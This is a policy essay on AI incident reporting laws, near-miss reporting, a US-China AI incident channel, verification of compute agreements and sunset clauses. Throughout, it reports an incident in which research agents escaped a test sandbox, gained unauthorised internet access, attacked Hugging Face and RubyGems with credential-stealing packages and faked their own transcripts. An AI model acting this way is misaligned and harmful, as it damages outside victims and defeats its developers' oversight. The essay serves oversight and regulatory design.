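An official can order a shutdown only after learning that something has gone wrong. OpenAI, the developer, has said that it learned of the July break-in only after the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

### Three jobs for a report

An incident report can warn others who are in danger, prompt someone with authority to act, or help people improve the other layers of containment. Each of these purposes requires its own readers, deadline and degree of secrecy.

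| Job | Who needs the report | How soon | What they need to know | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn others | Likely victims, and developers with the same weakness | Within hours | Addresses to block, stolen credentials, the flaw the agents used | Nobody until the flaw is closed |
| Prompt action | An official who can restrict the system | Within a day if agents are still active, otherwise within three | The developer, the model, where it is running and whether it has stopped | Other officials |
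| Improve the other layers | Evaluators, regulators and engineers | Within weeks or months | The full causes, including people's decisions | Everyone, once names and open flaws are out |

One form cannot do all this, because a warning is useless if it waits for a full investigation. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, OpenAI stated that the models were its own. In *The five-day gap*, Cameron treats this delay as the incident's main lesson for law firms. A confidential alert to the large developers on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the last agents, might have led OpenAI to the agents six days earlier.

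The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from its rules for frontier models, let a company send an incomplete first report and add details later. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* adds that the company must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation. Frontier developers need a similar rule. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt Artifactory on 4 July, they wiped the agents' message board, which was the best evidence of what had happened.

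### What four laws require

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three states define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or injury results.
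- A catastrophic risk materialises. The laws define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- A loss of control causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

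The table lists the duties in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the Illinois penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The deadlines in the EU code of practice come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and the maximum EU fine from Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT didn't break the AI Act*.

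| Question | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | The four kinds above | The same | The same | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Do near misses count? | Only some deception by a model | The same | The same | Unclear |
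| Does internal use count? | Yes, and large developers also send summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Yes, with regular summaries | Uncertain if the model has never been on the EU market |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | "Without undue delay"; under the code, five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
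| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

Only California's law was in force in July. The other two states' duties begin on 1 January 2027. The fines in California and New York apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a smaller company with a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it fails to. The European code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, so it is subject to the vaguer deadline in the Act.

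The choice between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline could have mattered in July. On 4 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had administrator rights over Artifactory. If the law had required a report of that, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, the day testing resumed, and a 15-day deadline on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. New York's deadline also runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding.

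None of the three state laws does much to warn others. California's officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to a developer exposed to the same weakness. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year. Victims can also send in reports, but the offices in California and New York are only required to review those from developers. Reviewing reports from the public is optional, even though the report that mattered in July would have come from the public.

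### A small escape under each definition

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test, breaks into a small company's server and copies its customer list. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $200,000.

The first three kinds of incident in the state laws plainly don't apply, because there is no injury and the damage is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. The remaining kind is deception. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack on Hugging Face met this part of the definition. The agents may simply have used every available means to finish a task, and a break-in with limited damage and no injuries is little evidence of a risk of mass harm.

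The Institute for Law & AI, the legal research organisation that published Arnold and Llerena's article, later noted that some agents had successfully faked their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to show (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). But a developer must report only if every condition is met. If its lawyers thought that three conditions were independent and that each had a 70% chance of applying, they would put the chance of a duty to report at only 34%. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the conditions require deception to be established before a report is due, when officials often need the report to find out whether a model deceived anyone.

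A model also doesn't count as a frontier model if it was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. Public data do not show whether OpenAI's research model was above this threshold.

| Rule | Must the developer report the small escape? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Probably not | No injury, and little sign of catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not | No physical damage, and the model was never on the market |
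| EU code and Commission guidelines | Perhaps | Whether the breach was "serious", and whether a marketed model took part |
| LawAI's proposed change to California's law | Yes | The model got round its developer's controls |

Data protection law might still lead to a report. If the customer list contained personal data, UK and EU rules would treat the theft as a breach even though no human carried it out, as HSF Kramer explains. But the duty to notify would fall mainly on the company that held the data, and the report would go to a privacy regulator with no particular reason to ask about the model.

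### Why European law may not have required a report

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the European AI Office. LawAI doubts that the AI Act clearly obliged it to.

The first problem is the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of weights, from a system, which is a model set up for some use. Its drafters originally had only systems in mind. They added duties for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but never adapted the definition. The only part that could plausibly cover the July attack is "serious harm to property", and property here seems to mean physical objects. California's law, by contrast, expressly includes intangible property.

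The European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights as examples. LawAI infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible and the code of practice supports it, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

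It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers models that nobody outside the company can use. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI's research model was never released there. LawAI thinks the incident must still be reported because of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July. The definition covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", and once Sol had triggered the duty, an honest report would have to cover the research model as well. An attack by unreleased models alone might not have to be reported. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports a related debate about the Act's exemption for research and testing. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, but lawyers disagree about whether that rules out a test that was supposed to be contained and wasn't.

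Companies' behavior so far fits LawAI's worry. OpenAI reported an incident in which agents took over a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and The Next Web could find no deadline that clearly applied. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. If OpenAI had reported this promptly, the AI Office might have asked about its sandboxes several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

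LawAI's argument from the purpose of the law may well persuade a judge, but it's of little use to an engineer who has to decide during an incident whether to report it. A better definition would list events that the engineer can recognise. For California, LawAI proposes that developers report every autonomous cyberattack by a model, every case of a model getting round its developer's controls, and any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, regardless of training compute. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, when staff noticed that agents had internet access they weren't allowed to have.

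Requiring developers to report minor cases would produce many reports. If ten developers each had 20 such cases a week, officials would receive about 10,000 reports a year. At two hours per report, reading them would occupy roughly 12 full-time staff, which a state the size of California can afford. Separating urgent cases from routine ones would still be better. A developer could report at once when a model touches an outsider's systems, and send a quarterly list of the attempts that its controls contained. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters, because these reports leave engineers free to deal with the emergency first.

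### What aviation learned about near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish them. NASA alerts the industry to urgent hazards and publishes the reports with identifying details removed. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People therefore have a reason to report and little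 to fear from doing so, and the alerts and published reports give them some evidence that somebody reads what they send.

AI companies have the same problem United had. Several developers use similar sandboxes and package stores, so an escape at one is a warning to the rest. An AI version of the reporting system would need the reports to go to a body that neither grants licences nor imposes fines.

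Anonymity would be much weaker for AI developers than for pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report that "agents used a package store as a message board" might identify the company at once. A regulator's promise not to fine a developer wouldn't stop victims from suing it. Near misses could also be harder to detect, since pilots usually notice one from inside the aircraft, while agents can hide one from the developer. Aviation forgives honest mistakes, but blanket immunity would also let a company that knowingly ran a dangerous test avoid penalties by filing a short form.

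For these reasons, the aviation model suits individual engineers better than companies. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose dangers, but only if their work involves the risk of critical safety incidents and they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who found the agents' first note in Artifactory on 12 May could not have claimed either belief, but a confidential near-miss channel would still accept the report.

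Companies need a more limited incentive. Under the EU regime, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. LawAI suggests that the AI Office go further and treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The weakness of this proposal is that the office would need some other source to check that a developer had reported them all.

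### Whether reports expose security flaws

Anyone who reads a detailed incident report can learn how to escape a sandbox or evade a monitor. The California Legislature gave this as its reason for exempting reports from public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. Keeping the reports secret within the office that receives them solves only part of the problem, because a collection of unrepaired weaknesses at every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies and AI agents.

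Storing incident reports in several places makes a breach more likely. If California, New York, Illinois and the EU each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 8%. California and New York allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal rule instead of their own, if officials approve one, but New York would still require a copy.

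The objection is a good reason to keep the first report short. An official deciding whether to act needs to know that agents have left a sandbox and are attacking outsiders, but does not need the code they used. The developer can keep the technical evidence on its own premises, where investigators can examine it, and release the details once everyone affected has had time to make repairs. LawAI would require developers to preserve such evidence for five years.

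The agents already know the flaw, so keeping everything about an incident secret mainly hides the flaw from the people who could fix it. Arnold and Llerena also point out that outside experts, working only from public facts, quickly raised many of the important questions about the July attack.

### Why firms under-report

A company that reports an incident may lose customers, attract lawsuits and help its competitors. Suppose it expects these to cost $20 million. A state fine of $1 million would not change its decision even if discovery were certain. If the company had revenue of $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Reporting would then be cheaper if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount were above about 1.3%. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, so the chance would have to be higher, but the European penalty is large enough that it could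 change the company's decision.

A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but it sets no minimum for those assessments, so a developer that examines less has less to disclose. LawAI proposes adding a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Even a company that looks hard can miss some. Anthropic's first search of test transcripts overlooked an incident from January.

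Regulators can estimate how many incidents they are missing if they have two separate sources. Suppose that in one year developers report 30 incidents, victims and outside evaluators report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the 20 incidents that others found, or 60%. If they report the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 38 incidents, so about 12 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher than 50, because a spectacular incident is more likely to appear on both lists than an obscure one.

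This method needs good reports from people other than the developer, which is another reason to read public reports. Embedded evaluators would help most with incidents that never leave the company, because those have no victim to report them. The company with the most reports may just be the most honest, so regulators should not treat it as the most dangerous. Punishing it would discourage other companies from reporting.

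### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Agents can attack a foreign country as easily as a neighbouring company. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. It left out the dispute over chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

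The United States and China announced an agreement at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day and called it a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The next exchange in a wider dialogue on risks and benefits was due by November.

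Little is public about how the channel will work. The announced wording does not define an incident, set a deadline or name the offices that will send and answer messages. It also does not specify whether the channel covers accidents at private companies, which have been the main source of trouble so far.

Incident reports between governments would be most useful for preventing mistaken retaliation. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government, just as Hugging Face first suspected an ordinary criminal. US officials could quickly explain that a company had lost control of its agents, list the addresses to block and say when the agents would stop.

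Washington can send that message only if it knows about the incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. American states have since added their own reporting requirements, but California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, then lets state officials decide whether to tell the federal government. In July, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until nine days after it began, so there would have been nothing to send over a hotline during that time.

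Mistrust could also discourage governments from using the line. A government that reports an escape reveals something about its most advanced models and the weaknesses in its security, and the other side may suspect that the "accident" is a cover story. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine test messages and reports of minor incidents would be an easy way to start, and would give each side some basis for judging the other's word. Neither could yet verify the other's claim to have shut down a data centre.

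## Inspecting data centres across borders

A government that agrees to limit its own AI developers will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. Its inspectors would need to find out where another country's AI chips are, what they are running and whether any are hidden.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks. They assume that each country first declares its large computing sites and the jobs it runs on them. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared jobs happened as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that the declared sites ran no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared sites. A country can cheat by getting past any one of these checks, so the scheme is about as reliable as the weakest check.

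### The methods and how ready they are

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where the declared chips are | Ordinary record-keeping, but officials would have to trace older chips |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs a software update, and doubts about security remain |
| Site visits | Whether a site matches its declaration | Decades of use in arms control |
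| Satellite and power data | Where the large sites are | Available now, but weak against small sites |
| Records signed by the chips | What each chip ran | Limited versions exist, and attackers could probably defeat them |
| Repeating declared jobs, tapping cables, metering power | Whether the declared jobs are real, and whether there were others | Unsolved research problems |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Ready, with uncertain results |
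| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use now, with uncertain results |

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, while 16 need about as much as a home charger for an electric car. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) say they think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A country could hide a large site from satellites by building it underwater, but Baker and colleagues point out that it might then have to hire one of the few firms able to do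 this, whose staff could reveal the project.

Chips could provide the most precise evidence by signing a cryptographic proof of each job, as they might for a metered licence. But Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current chips to be hackable. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the technology, and engineers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

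Inspectors could instead check a declared job from outside the chip. They would pick random stretches of a training run, repeat them on chips they trust and see whether the results match. If 5% of the stretches were false, repeating 60 random stretches would expose at least one false one about 95% of the time. But a developer might be able to fake records that pass this test, and researchers are still working on how to catch such fakes. Inspectors could also use power meters, or taps on the cables between chips, to find out whether the site did more work than it declared.

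Methods that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, and any of them might have reported a violation. But a government could restrict a forbidden project to a few loyal, closely watched staff. Such a project will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

### Smuggled chips and location checks

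A chip register has to work even when owners move chips illegally, as some already do. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching countries where US export rules forbid them, including China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes through universities and South-East Asian middlemen. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If 1% of a purchase that size went to secret sites, those sites would have more than 20,000 chips.

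One remedy is to have each chip help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = delay × speed of light ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation would not work as well, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

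The timing proves only that the chip's secret key is nearby. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key and could then use it to answer from an approved address while the chip ran elsewhere. They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks, which correctly identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. CSET recommends combining timed signals with physical inspections to follow up leads, but thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

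The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately, but not in writing, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In November the bill was one of three on chip security that could become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking is not yet viable and could do more harm than good. The bill says it does not require an off switch, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out, although a common fear is that tracking would put one in every exported chip.

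Location checks would probably help against smugglers, who have to worry about the police. Like metered licences, they are much weaker against a hostile government, so a treaty also needs a way to count chips that doesn't depend on data from the chips themselves.

### Why counting chips comes before visiting sites

Suppose a country declares 200 sites, four of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 50 at random. The probability that they miss all four is:

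150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 ≈ 0.31

They therefore catch at least one about 69% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Situation, with 50 random visits | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| Four declared sites are cheating | 69% |
| The same, but a visit reveals cheating only half the time | 41% |
| One declared site is cheating | 25% |
| Four undeclared sites are cheating | 0% |

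More visits help in the first three cases. If cheating continues at the four declared sites and inspectors choose 50 sites afresh the following year, the chance of catching at least one over the two years rises to 90%. Visiting 105 sites in a single year would give a 95% chance. But inspectors would learn nothing about a secret site even if they visited all 200 declared sites every week.

Chip accounting can at least show that a secret site may exist. If sales records show that a country has bought five million chips, but its register and certificates of destruction account for 4.9 million, then 100,000 are missing. Those could fill ten sites of 10,000 chips each, so inspectors would have reason to search. The count has to be accurate, because an error of 1% would amount to 50,000 chips. The MIRI draft closes one gap by treating broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

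New chips are easier to count than old ones because few factories make them. Some proposals would therefore track only new chips and let the old ones become obsolete. Scher and colleagues reject this, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their treaty would let people keep using existing models but stop developers from training more capable ones.

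| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are far stricter than the domestic caps Aguirre proposes. The ban begins at a thousandth of his training cap and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, and between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, and chose low ones because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

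To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues prefer declared sites to remote monitoring because they think chips secure enough for a hostile setting would take another two to five years to develop.

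The treaty's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would appoint the head of a technical body that runs the registers and coordinates inspections. In an emergency, the head could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Giving both countries a veto makes them more likely to join, but it could also protect one that cheats. The council decides by consensus whether to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another country suspects. Read on its own, the consensus clause would let either country block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

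The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in three years, work that needs 16 H100s today would need less than one, and inspectors would have to monitor individual chips. The treaty would therefore ban research that advances general AI, with exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues think that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

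Research would be much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a researcher can test some ideas on a small cluster and carry the results across a border in their head. Restricting research still has a sound purpose, since fixed compute limits go out of date.

A country that broke the treaty would first face diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, other members could disrupt the project, and moving chips to known sites would make them easier to disable. An attack on a data centre could start a war, so the treaty needs several steps between suspicion and force. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the accusing country could ask for an explanation, then demand a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks on one site, and then a temporary pause in that site's work.

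### Six ways to check any agreed rule

Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the governments. Their methods could enforce a training limit or a milder rule, such as requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. The methods cover only very large jobs, which use thousands of chips for months.

The proposal has six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, one uses cable taps, and one uses external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle carry out all four checks by itself, so using all six would provide a lot of redundancy.

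The six layers are not fully independent. If they were, and each caught a given violation half the time, together they would catch it 98% of the time. But the three technical layers still depend on unfinished research, and a small, loyal team might evade all three layers that rely on people. At that rate, the human layers would catch 88% of violations if they failed independently, but only 50% if they always failed together. The technical layers would therefore be worth building even if they were no more reliable than the human ones. They would also strengthen the human layers, because a government would need more accomplices to tamper with the equipment.

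The equipment's required accuracy depends on the rule. A site with 10,000 H100s running at half its maximum speed performs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A secret run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would be less than 3% of that, which a power meter could easily miss. A run of 10²⁶ would occupy the whole site for almost eight months. Baker and colleagues think outside sensors suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. MIRI's limits would also require inspectors on site and, eventually, reliable records from the chips.

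### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA already does much of what an AI inspectorate would have to do. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its cameras show whether anyone has tampered with them, and its inspectors visit facilities under construction to check for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues think both practices would work for data centres. There is also a precedent for inspections in Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

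The IAEA's experience also supports making an inventory of data centres before inspecting them. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, but the scale of the country's secret weapons programme emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar help to find undeclared data centres.

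The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker on what inspectors can find. Work with uranium leaves particles that they can collect on a cotton swab, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls to a third each year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. If a developer finished a forbidden model and sent its weights abroad over the internet, inspectors who later found the data centre would be too late to stop the model from spreading.

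The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. A similar record for AI would be a major achievement if the aim were to expose reckless developers and slow them down, but it would not meet MIRI's standard that no superintelligence be built anywhere.

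### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Inspectors could steal a developer's weights or algorithms, but they can count chips without seeing any weights. A list of data centres could also help a military planner choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk.

Checking what the chips are doing threatens secrecy more. One solution is to run an agreed test on encrypted data and release only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Another solution is a jointly guarded computing site, where the inspectors secure the machines and the host country controls what leaves the building. Neither has yet faced a determined rival government.

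MIRI's draft would let the technical body's staff review all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. It forbids inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember a clever method. Secrecy is therefore a strong objection to this review, though a weak one to a chip register. Two rivals could reasonably start with the register while researchers improve the confidential tests.

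### Splitting a training run among small sites

A cheat could also split a forbidden run among many clusters, each small enough to escape registration. Under the MIRI draft, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

Larger training runs are harder to hide. A cluster of 16 H100s needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so two clusters could do it in one year for about $1 million, if slow connections between them wasted no time. A run as large as Grok 4's would need 1,000 such clusters for a year, at a cost of about $500 million. If each cluster had an independent 1% chance of exposure during the year, two clusters would have a 98% chance of both staying hidden, while the chance that all 1,000 would stay hidden is about one in 23,000.

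The possibility of splitting up a run is therefore a serious objection to MIRI's low limit, but a much weaker one to a limit near today's frontier. Baker and colleagues reply that chip ownership records and whistleblowers could still expose a network of fairly small clusters. They concede that a network of thousands of consumer devices would defeat methods for monitoring AI chips. Inspectors would then have to rely on informants, although a network that large would probably involve many people.

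### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are still far from inspecting each other's data centres. Their September agreement set up a dialogue on AI, alongside the incident hotline. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

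Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see inside the other country's command systems. A limit on large training runs is easier to check, because data centres are visible from space and their chips come from a few factories.

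Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency. The two governments could start by exchanging lists of their sites with more than 100,000 chips. Each could check the other's list against its own satellite images without admitting inspectors. Sharing test methods, as Bessent proposes, would also help, because the two countries cannot agree on which models are too dangerous until they measure danger in the same way.

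## Setting expiry dates for licences and laws

Expiry dates, or sunset clauses, force governments to review rules written for older models. But legislatures are busy and often divided, so the effect of an expiry date depends largely on what happens if nobody acts before it.

### What happens when time runs out

| What expires | If nobody acts | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for one model | The developer has to stop using or selling the model | A safe and useful service stops |
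| An emergency order against a model | The model can run again | A dangerous model restarts |
| A safety law | Developers no longer have to test models, report incidents or apply for licences | Protection disappears |
| A technical threshold | Unclear, unless the law provides a fallback | The rule covers every model, or none |

An activity must stop when its licence expires but becomes permitted when the safety law restricting it expires, so a developer's obligations can depend on which expires first. Suppose a law requires developers to renew their licences every year, and the law ends after three years. A developer whose licence runs out in month 35 must satisfy the licensing office or switch the model off, but one whose licence runs out in month 37 can carry on without approval. A developer refused renewal in month 35 could wait for the law to end and then switch the model back on.

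If a law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and that figure expires without a replacement, a court would have to decide what the law now covers. It is safer to keep the old figure in force and require the regulator to confirm or change it every year, with published reasons. In comments to a California working group, LawAI predicted that the state's legislators would probably omit any way of updating thresholds unless someone championed the idea.

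### Research on temporary laws

A legislature can repeal a permanent law at any time, so an expiry date mainly shifts the burden of finding a majority from the law's opponents to its supporters. The American legal scholar Jacob Gersen analysed this shift in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) and argued that lawmakers should usually prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk, because they will know more by the time they have to decide again. An expiry date can also help a bill to pass, since doubters concede less by agreeing to a temporary law.

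Sofia Ranchordás, who studies law and technology, compared sunset clauses with experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental law applies a rule to a limited group for a limited time, so that officials can study the results before extending it to everyone. Ranchordás thinks both tools suit fast-changing technology, as long as lawmakers plan a proper evaluation. Without an evaluation, an expiry date only guarantees that politicians will argue about the law again.

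Experiments are difficult with frontier AI because there are few developers, and no government would leave half of them without safeguards for comparison. Some smaller questions are easier to test. For example, officials could compare how often incident reports arrive in time to be useful under New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline.

### Routine renewals and accidental lapses

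Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines gave critics some leverage, and in 2024 Congress added restrictions and extended the power for only two years. But it is hard for Congress to end a power that agencies use every day. Another surveillance power, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, did lapse in March 2020 after lawmakers and President Trump could not agree on changes.

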